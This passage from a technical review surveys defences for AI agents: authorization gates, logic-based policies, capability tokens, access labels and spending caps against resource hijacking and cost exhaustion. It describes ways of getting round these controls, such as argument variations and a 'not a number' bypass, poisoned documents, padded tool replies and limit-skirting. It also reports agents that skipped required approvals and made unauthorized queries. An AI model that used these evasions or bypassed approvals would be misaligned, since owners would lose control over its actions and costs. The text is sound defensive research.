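Mellafe Zuvic then tried to get around the gate with 48 fixed variations, such as altered tool names, wrong data types and odd amounts, and none succeeded. In a second test, another model, GLM-5.2, spent 40 rounds looking for a way through and was given the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. Of the other rounds, nine produced malformed calls and two produced permissible ones. ScopeGate also denied none of ten benign calls.

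The samples are small, especially for the benign calls. Zero errors in ten benign calls is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, which would make the gate unusable in a busy company. The attack tests cover one author's list of variations and one attacking model with a limited number of rounds, and Mellafe Zuvic does not claim that they show more than this.

The tests mainly check whether the code applies its rules correctly. The fixed variations exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which refused amounts above the ceiling but accepted the special value "not a number", because computers don't treat that value as greater than anything. The tests can't show whether an operator would write the right rules.

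ScopeGate would probably approve the supplier's training job because the training tool is on the list, the settings are ordinary, and the job involves no payment. Per-call authorization is meant to take the requester into account, but the published procedure never checks who made the request. It uses the session only to look for the idempotency key. An operator would have to add that check and have the harness supply the requester's name.

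ResGate would therefore stop the supplier but miss the payout that a poisoned document prompts halfway through a colleague's task, and ScopeGate would do the reverse. An owner could run both, but neither would stop the head of research from training her brother's model.

The money ceiling also applies to each call separately, so fifty different refunds of $100 would all pass. *AGATE* (2026) keeps a ledger for each authorization and limits the total amount and the number of uses, as well as each single call.

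### Rules about what happened before

Some decisions depend on earlier events, which a single call doesn't contain. FORGE, a system presented by Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records messages, tool calls and results, and links each one to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before a call runs, FORGE tests it against rules written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. One of the simplest rules is

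Deny(*a*) :- ProtectedAPICall(*a*), not HasApproval(*a*).

It blocks any action that calls a protected service and has no approval in its history. A company could protect its GPU the same way by requiring approval from the head of research.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on a group of agents that assess the side effects of drugs. An agent could query the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-label database only if a supervisor had given approval in the same session and the agent was working for a logged-in user with the right role. Without enforcement, the agents usually skipped the approval and made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials. When FORGE enforced the rule, they made none, and their conclusions were still correct in all 15 trials. The average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59 because the agents sought approval only after being refused.

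Nobody was attacking these agents, so the test measured carelessness, not hijacking. It is still the FORGE test most relevant to who may use a resource, and it includes a role and an approval limited to one session, both of which ResGate's test lacked.

With a record of earlier events, a rule could also block any job influenced by an untrusted file, such as the poisoned log. But FORGE links each of the model's messages to everything the model had been given to read. Once the agent has read the log, every later action counts as influenced by it, including the repair that the researcher wanted.

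Palumbo and colleagues measured this trade-off on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which TaskBound is modelled. The agent completed 84% of its ordinary tasks without FORGE and 33% under a strict policy that blocked consequential actions after contact with untrusted content. A more selective policy, which checked whether the user had asked for an action's effect and where the action's arguments came from, raised this to 63%, still about a quarter fewer tasks than the agent completed without FORGE.

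### Tokens that expire and labels that stay

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) returns to Hardy's preferred solution, the capability. The agent has no standing permissions, so for each tool call it declares one of a fixed set of purposes and applies for a token. A policy engine checks seven conditions, including whether the rules permit that purpose, whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and whether a trusted source supports sensitive arguments such as a payment's recipient. The resulting token covers one kind of action on one resource. In the paper's banking example, it allows a single transfer within 30 seconds.

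AgentCap includes purpose in its rules, unlike ResGate and ScopeGate. But the model declares the purpose, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say this doesn't prove good intentions. AgentCap prevents the agent from obtaining a token for one declared purpose and using it for another. The declared purpose of the supplier's job, fine-tuning a model, would be accurate, and the company's rules have to permit that purpose for its own staff. The system also treats the user's task as trusted, so it would accept the job's arguments because they come from the supplier's own instructions.

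When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's token can't have a larger budget or a longer life than the first agent's. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker on the same principle. In their simulations, a hijacked second agent could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when it inherited the first agent's full credential. They work for VotalAI, which sells controls of this sort, and they wrote the scenarios themselves.

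They also noted that a stolen token works if the thief can pass for the agent it belongs to, so the protection is only as strong as the identity check. ResGate has the same limit. If a harness passed it a chat display name as the verified user, ResGate would apply the real owner's permissions to an impostor like the one in *Agents of Chaos*.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses mandatory access control, which applies central rules that no program can override. Its system, SEAgent, labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and how private and trustworthy its output is. SEAgent also labels agents and databases. Four general rules cover all the tools in the paper's tests. One of these rules blocks sensitive writing or executing once the agent has taken in unverified outside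 content.

The labels can expose a confused deputy among agents. In a case study, a browsing agent from an unknown developer asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent was trustworthy and had the authority to open it, but SEAgent traced the request to the unverified browsing agent and blocked it.

SEAgent labels agents, tools and databases but not users, so its rules can't refer to users. Ji and colleagues instead keep each user's conversation and memory separate, and for this reason they ran no tests with a malicious user. This separation prevents a guest's words from entering the owner's session, but it doesn't determine what the guest may ask for in their own session.

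The supplier's training request would probably pass, since no unverified agent is involved and SEAgent allows anything that no rule forbids. If the company labelled attachments as unverified content, the rule would block both his job and the head of research's. The rules also offer little protection against amplification. They would allow sixty paid searches because a search only reads.

### Which of these tests involved resource abuse?

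FORGE, AgentCap and SEAgent all have results on AgentDojo, which tests whether planted text can divert an agent working for a legitimate user. The table gives the percentages without and with each system. The FORGE row is for the more selective policy, and both of its conditions include a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| System and model | Attack success, without | Attack success, with | User's task completed under attack, without | User's task completed under attack, with |
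|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.9 | 72.5 | 63.8 |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6 | 5.1 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 | 0.0 | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| SEAgent | 39.1 | 0.0 | not reported | not reported |

All three systems work well against this kind of attack. The results in the table can't be used to rank them, because the attacks and settings differed. Without any defence, 25% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in Palumbo and colleagues' test, and 46% did in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's.

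AgentCap and SEAgent also reduced attacks on InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions that aim at direct harm or data theft. FORGE also has results on leaks and customer service rules. Some of the attacks in these benchmarks try to move a user's money, which overlaps with resource abuse. But only ResGate has been tested on cases where someone openly asks an agent to use its owner's resources for the requester's benefit. None of the five systems has a published result on resource amplification.

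FORGE and AgentCap could still help against resource abuse. FORGE could refuse a paid search that only a tool's reply had suggested, and AgentCap's call budgets could end a long chain of calls. These expectations are reasonable given how the systems work, and a benchmark such as DoW-Bench could test them.

### Someone has to write the rules

Checking a call against fixed rules takes almost no time. Every check that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao timed took less than 0.2 milliseconds, and FORGE's median was under one millisecond, while AgentDoG took 8 to 10 seconds to reach a verdict. Most of the work is in writing the policy and keeping it correct.

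Even short policies can contain mistakes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote one for a customer-service agent with eight permissions, and their analysis tool found that two of its rules together made it impossible to delete a customer. In one set of tests, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both because its labels treated Wikipedia as unverified, which stopped the agent from booking an appointment after looking something up. Policies can also allow too much, and some of the attacks that still worked against AgentCap used arguments or data fields that the policy left unprotected.

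Language models could help write the rules. Palumbo and colleagues used one to translate an airline's and a retailer's written rules, hundreds of lines for each, into Datalog. They warn that such a translation isn't guaranteed to be correct and needs checking against the original. *MetaPermit* (2026) reduces the number of rules needed. A model describes each call in a few standard terms, such as whether the user's request justifies the call's arguments, and fixed rules are applied to that description. The description is much like ResGate's form, filled in for every call.

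*ToolFence* (2026) uses a model to turn the user's request into rules for that one task, with exact values and a limit on calls, before the agent reads any outside content. This suits Li's researcher, whose request is legitimate even though the log is not. If the supplier makes the request, though, the model will write rules that permit the supplier's job. Mellafe Zuvic excludes all model-written rules, even those written in advance, arguing that whatever corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule used to check it. That is safer, but people then have to write all the rules.

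Another option is to have a person decide each time instead of relying on a fixed rule. *Agenra* (2026) lets a reviewer approve one exact call for one use, so the agent can't change the arguments afterwards or use the approval twice. This is sensible for a large training run but impractical for every web search.

The rules missing for hijacking are about what a resource may be used for and who may benefit from it. The airline and the retailer already had written refund policies, so Palumbo and colleagues had something to translate into fixed rules. A company is much less likely to have written down which projects may use its GPU, who may receive the resulting models, or whose work its official account may recommend. Staff usually settle these questions by asking a manager or by knowing what would be frowned upon.

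Purpose is also harder to verify than identity, because there is no equivalent of a login to prove that a model is for company use. Instead of purpose, an owner can have code check facts such as an approved project number, a manager's approval earlier in the session, or a delivery address inside the company. A dishonest colleague could still give the wrong project number, but there would be a record of it.

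Some cases would remain unclear even with good records. Suppose the supplier wants to fine-tune a model to inspect the parts it makes for the company. Both firms would benefit, and a reasonable manager might approve the job, or approve ten hours but not a hundred. Until someone decides, ResGate will refuse the job because the supplier isn't on the list, while SEAgent will run it because no rule forbids it.

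## Can spending limits contain the damage?

A company can decide how much it is willing to lose on the supplier's training job before it decides whether the job is legitimate. A limit of ten GPU hours, or ten cents a session, applies to everyone, so nobody has to work out who is asking or why. Choosing the limit is hard because agents waste resources even when nobody attacks them, and a limit that leaves no room for this waste will stop the owner's own work.

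### Overruns without an attacker

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, from public bug reports on 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. One user of Claude Code spent $235 in four days on an agent that was condensing its own history in a loop. Another user reported a loss of about $2,150, the largest in the catalogue. In a third project, a component meant only to observe an agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to its model in a single call.

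Khan also gathered 47 related reports, mostly requests for a spending limit or admissions by a project's maintainers that one was missing or broken. Of all 110 reports, 27 concern retry loops, in which an agent repeats a failing step and each attempt costs money. Another 22 concern costs that users couldn't see properly, and 11 concern agents that hand work to several others at once. These counts are rough, because the two people who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately.

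The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed software, but it can't establish how common they are, because Khan searched for words such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". Khan also acknowledges that the line between a confirmed incident and a feature request depends partly on convention, so the figure of 63 could have been somewhat different.

Maintainers often fixed these bugs within days. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, though a catalogue of users' complaints would be unlikely to include one.

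### Searching for what is already there

Some waste is too small for anyone to report. *LLM within MCP Matters* (Cho, Jeon et al., 2026) tested 24 models on an MCP server for Korean law. Fetching a law from this server normally takes two calls, one to search for the law's identification number and one to retrieve the text. The server's instructions list the identification numbers of the 20 most requested laws so that models can skip the first call. All five test questions were about laws on that list.

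Nine of the 24 models went straight to the right law in fewer than 15% of trials. Without the search tool, 23 of the 24 did so in at least 98%. Nearly all the models could read the table, but many stopped using it when a search tool was available.

Newer models weren't reliably more efficient. GPT-4.1 used the table in 99% of trials and GPT-5 in 1%. A strongly worded instruction to use the table increased its use by most models, but GPT-5.2's use fell from 5% to zero. If an owner switches models, the same job may therefore take twice as many tool calls, and a limit that suited the old model may interrupt ordinary work.

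Cho and colleagues used one server and single questions, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. A search also isn't always wasteful, since a model may have good reason to check a number it found in a table.

### What to count, and when to check

Many frameworks let a developer limit the number of steps an agent takes. These limits are easy to set, but steps vary widely in cost. Khan ran a retry loop with a budget of about half a cent under the step limits of the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. With a Claude model, spending was up to 14 times the budget. *ThinkTrap*, a 2026 study of language model services, gives a similar warning about limits on the number of requests, because it found that a single prompt can trigger extremely long output.

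A limit in dollars avoids this problem, but an agent can still exceed it if the tool enforcing it adds up the cost only after each call. Two of the tools that Khan tested do this, so they allow one call that goes over the limit and block the next. A tool can instead reserve the highest possible cost of a call before sending it. Suppose 4 cents remain, the input of the next call costs 1 cent, and the longest reply allowed would cost 5. A tool that checks afterwards sends the call and may end up 2 cents over, while one that reserves first refuses the call, even if the reply would have cost only 1 cent.

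Reserving funds therefore prevents overspending but causes some premature refusals. Khan's default method set aside four to six times what calls cost. It also relies on a firm maximum for the reply's length, and Khan notes that some reasoning models generate hidden tokens that the provider bills for but the usual maximum doesn't cover.

Sub-agents that share a budget can overspend it because several can check the balance before any of them has paid. When Khan reproduced this fault, a simple counter allowed overspending in all 30 runs, while a counter that made each sub-agent wait its turn always prevented it. Khan also built a budget in the programming language Rust that makes the compiler reject programs in which two agents could spend the same money. This prevented overspending too, but its advantage over a correctly written counter is that it protects against programmers' mistakes. For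 a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well.

### Four limits in the harness

Zhang and colleagues, who built DoW-Bench, put their limits in the harness, which has access to the history, the running cost and the next call before sending it. Ordinary code checks the prompt's size and growth, the number of tool calls and the total spend. The researchers tested three settings.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
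|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Prompt tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth in the prompt since the last turn, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spend per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The code also caps tool calls within one turn, and the growth limit has a second trigger for sessions that start small. Under the moderate setting, the code stops a session if its prompt grows in one turn by more than 2,000 tokens and by more than three times the size of the first prompt.

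In the earlier example, an agent makes 20 calls and reads 610,000 tokens. Its first prompt is 2,000 tokens long and each reply adds 3,000, which is too little to trigger the moderate growth limit. But the limit on consecutive tool calls would end the session at the sixth turn, when the agent would have read at most 57,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues then replayed 41 multi-turn attacks by checking their recorded token counts and tool calls against the limits. The limits stopped all 41 under each of the three settings, and the growth limit usually acted first. The moderate setting stopped the simplest attack after 2.2 cents with the growth limit and after 15.1 cents without it. The second figure is above the ten-cent cap because the spending check stops only the call after the one that crosses the cap.

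A much simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 prompt tokens, did nearly as well. In a smaller replay, it stopped all six types of attack, though it took between four and five turns on average instead of just over two. An owner with little time could start with this ceiling.

### What replay can't show

The tool's recorded replies stay the same whatever the limits are, so replaying them can't show what an attacker would do after discovering the limits. Such an attacker would probably try to stay just below each limit or spread the cost over many sessions.

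To test the first possibility, Zhang and colleagues wrote seven sequences by hand with full knowledge of the moderate setting, most of them designed to avoid the growth limit. The other limits stopped these, and no sequence cost more than 10.5 cents. They also ran 25 attacks live. The limits stopped 23, and the model provider's cap on message size stopped the other two. The live runs show that the code works inside a running agent, but the researchers designed both the attacks and the defence. A stronger test would let other people attack the system repeatedly.

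Of the defences, a spending cap depends least on the attacker's behaviour. If the harness counts costs correctly, no session can go much beyond the cap, however cleverly a tool words its replies. But the cap resets with each session. With a ten-cent cap, a company with 10,000 affected sessions a day would still lose about $900 a day, down from the roughly $7,000 estimated earlier. The owner therefore also needs a daily or monthly limit on total spending.

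### When legitimate work reaches the limit

Only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs triggered the moderate growth limit, but these runs averaged about three turns. Zhang and colleagues also tried 60 runs of longer tasks with 8 to 12 steps, and the moderate limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted every run at the sixth turn.

A revised rule counted a long series of tool calls against the agent only if the history was also growing too fast. This rule interrupted none of the 60 runs, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But the ten-cent cap then stopped seven of the longer runs before they finished.

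These settings would be too tight for some agents. At full price, a typical harmless request to Claude in Dong and Lu's tests would have cost more than the ten-cent cap. Zhang and colleagues advise owners to set limits from their own workloads instead of copying the experimental ones.

An owner can also start with a small budget and release more as the task advances. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Mistral Small 4 on 24 legitimate tasks, each with ten milestones. A milestone counted only if the harness could verify it without relying on claims by the model or a tool. One policy kept the cap at 10 cents, while the other raised it to 13 cents after seven milestones and to 16 after all ten, which left money for the final answer.

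With the fixed cap, the agent finished 13 tasks, and the cap interrupted nine. With the growing budget, it finished 22 and was never interrupted. Tool failures stopped the other two tasks under each policy. The average session cost 9.9 cents with the fixed cap and 11.3 cents with the growing budget.

This comparison doesn't isolate the value of checking progress, because the second policy also allowed more spending. A fixed cap of 16 cents might have let as many tasks finish. Checking progress should help most during an attack, when a session that makes no progress would stay capped at 10 cents. But none of these 24 tasks involved an attack.

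The order of the runs mattered too. The fixed cap let 4 of 12 tasks finish when tested first and 9 of 12 when tested second, probably because the provider charged less for text it had recently processed. The growing budget let 11 of 12 finish whether it was tested first or second. A cap close to the normal cost of a task can therefore be high enough one hour and too low the next, even if the agent does the same work.

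### Keeping, deleting or compressing the history

The harness can also make each call cheaper by deleting or compressing old tool replies. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, keeping them in full raised costs by 21% to 36%, which was only about a hundredth of a cent per session, but the savings from trimming them would be larger in a longer session.

Deleting old replies is risky because the agent may need them later. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks whose answers required a record from every step. When the harness replaced old replies with short notes about their source, the agent completed only 2 of the 12 tasks with each of two providers, Groq and Mistral.

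To compress the history, fixed code extracted the facts from each reply without calling a model. The agent then completed 11 tasks with Groq and 10 with Mistral, about as many as with the full history. Compression seems clearly better than deletion for work of this kind. It may do less well on a long web page or an error log, where it is hard to write code that picks out the details that will matter. Compression also doesn't limit the number of calls, so it works best alongside a cap on calls.

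### Bounded Autonomy's ledger

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines spending limits with checks on progress. The Host, trusted software outside the agent, divides each task into fixed subtasks before work begins. The agent decides how to do each subtask, but it can't add subtasks or change the conditions for completing them.

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to change a booking. The Host first sets a token budget for the subtask of finding the booking, based on how many tokens similar subtasks used in normal runs. When the agent has finished, the Host checks the airline's records and issues a certificate if they meet the condition for completion. The next subtask becomes available only after the Host issues that certificate. A success message from a tool has no effect, and the Host never gives a subtask a second ordinary budget, even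 if the agent retries it or restarts.

Every model call goes through a gateway that reserves its maximum cost in advance, as in Khan's method. The Host's ledger keeps the following equation true throughout the task:

*H* = *S* + *P* + *N* + *U* + *R*.

Here *H* is the token cap for the whole task, *S* the tokens already spent, *P* those reserved for calls in progress, *N* those left in the subtasks' accounts, *U* those not yet given to any subtask, and *R* those left in a recovery pool. Before a call with 20,000 input tokens and up to 16,000 output tokens, the gateway moves 36,000 tokens from *N* to *P*. If the call uses only 23,000, the gateway moves those to *S* and returns the other 13,000 to *N*. Transfers between accounts never add tokens, so total spending can't exceed *H*.

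The recovery pool covers interrupted work. It contains 10% of the cap, allows at most three attempts per task, and is never refilled. An attacker who keeps causing failures can use up the pool but can't get a new one.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, mostly in customer service. Without an attack, the system made little difference to task completion or token use. The agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash completed 76% of tasks either way, and its token use rose by 0.2% with the system. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completion rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%.

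The effect of protection depended on the attack. With Qwen, a single tool reply padded with 512 kilobytes of text raised average use from about 179,000 tokens to 913,000 in the unprotected agent, but only to about 211,000 in the protected one, which completed slightly fewer tasks. When the attack added smaller blocks of text up to four times, protection reduced token use by 22.5%, but task completion fell from 57% to 43%. When the attack repeated false error messages, protection reduced token use by only 5%.

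Across all strengths of the padded-reply attack, the protected agent completed 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and 23% without it. A hard limit with no provision for interrupted work can evidently prevent the agent from finishing much of the owner's legitimate work.

The researchers compared the full system only with an agent that had none of its safeguards, and they tested only recovery separately. A plain token cap and a limit on the size of tool replies might have achieved much of the same saving. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so nobody has tested how well the system works against an attacker who studies its rules.

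The guarantee on total spending also requires that the Host and gateway be secure, that every model call pass through the gateway, and that the provider respect the maximum length of replies. The Host needs reliable records to check each subtask. An airline has such records, but a researcher who asks an agent to explore an unfamiliar problem may not be able to list the subtasks in advance.

The ledger counts only model tokens, not the fees that tools charge. In the tests, the gateway allowed up to 400 tool calls per task. The sixty paid searches in the earlier printer example would fall within that limit, although the gateway also checks for repeated calls that make no progress and might stop the searches on that basis.

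### How often do agents have limits?

In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues present AgentDoS, a tool that looks for flaws that can exhaust an agent's resources. It does this by fuzzing, or running a program many times on altered inputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, AgentDoS found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. The sample is small, and finding a flaw doesn't show that anyone has exploited it, but the result fits Khan's catalogue, where maintainers admit in 28 reports that a limit was missing or broken.

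Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public repositories, which held MCP servers and the software that connects them to agents, for the four kinds of limit. Only 71 repositories (1.9%) contained any visible sign of one, and none contained all four. The search relied on patterns in the code, but it seems to have been accurate. The researchers checked 20 positive and 20 negative results by hand and found no errors, and a further check of 80 negative results found no missed limits.

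The low figure shows that owners can't count on tool providers to limit costs for them, but not how many owners have set limits of their own. MCP servers supply tools, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness should enforce the limits, because only the harness has access to the whole session's history and budget. There is no obvious reason, for example, for a weather server to include a cap on its users' model bills. The search also couldn't detect a monthly limit that an owner had set in an account with a model provider.

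### What a cap leaves open

A spending cap limits the loss from any abuse it measures. But a cap low enough to stop an unauthorized approval, one of LeechHijack's extra questions, or the supplier's training job would also stop the agent's normal work.

Owners can set limits in other units, such as one public post a day. That would prevent a flood of posts, but the agent could still use its one permitted post on the outsider's behalf. Actions like this need authorization checks because the harm depends on who benefits rather than on the amount.

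An attacker can also exhaust a budget deliberately to shut an agent down. Suppose a company allows its public agent $300 a month and caps each session at 10 cents. Someone who can trigger 3,000 sessions that reach the cap will make the agent unavailable until the next month. The company benefits from knowing the most it can lose, but its customers go without the service. Kelly and colleagues made the same point about caps in serverless computing.

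A separate allowance for each requester would stop one person from using up everybody's share, provided the harness can verify who is asking and an attacker can't open more accounts. It wouldn't help against a malicious tool that many legitimate users call, because the tool could use up each user's allowance in turn. A limit on how much any one tool can add to the bill would be more useful in that case.

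Security checks also need their own quota. If they share one with the agent's ordinary work, exhausting it can disable them. When Ma, Li and colleagues made such checks fail in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), agents carried on without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs.
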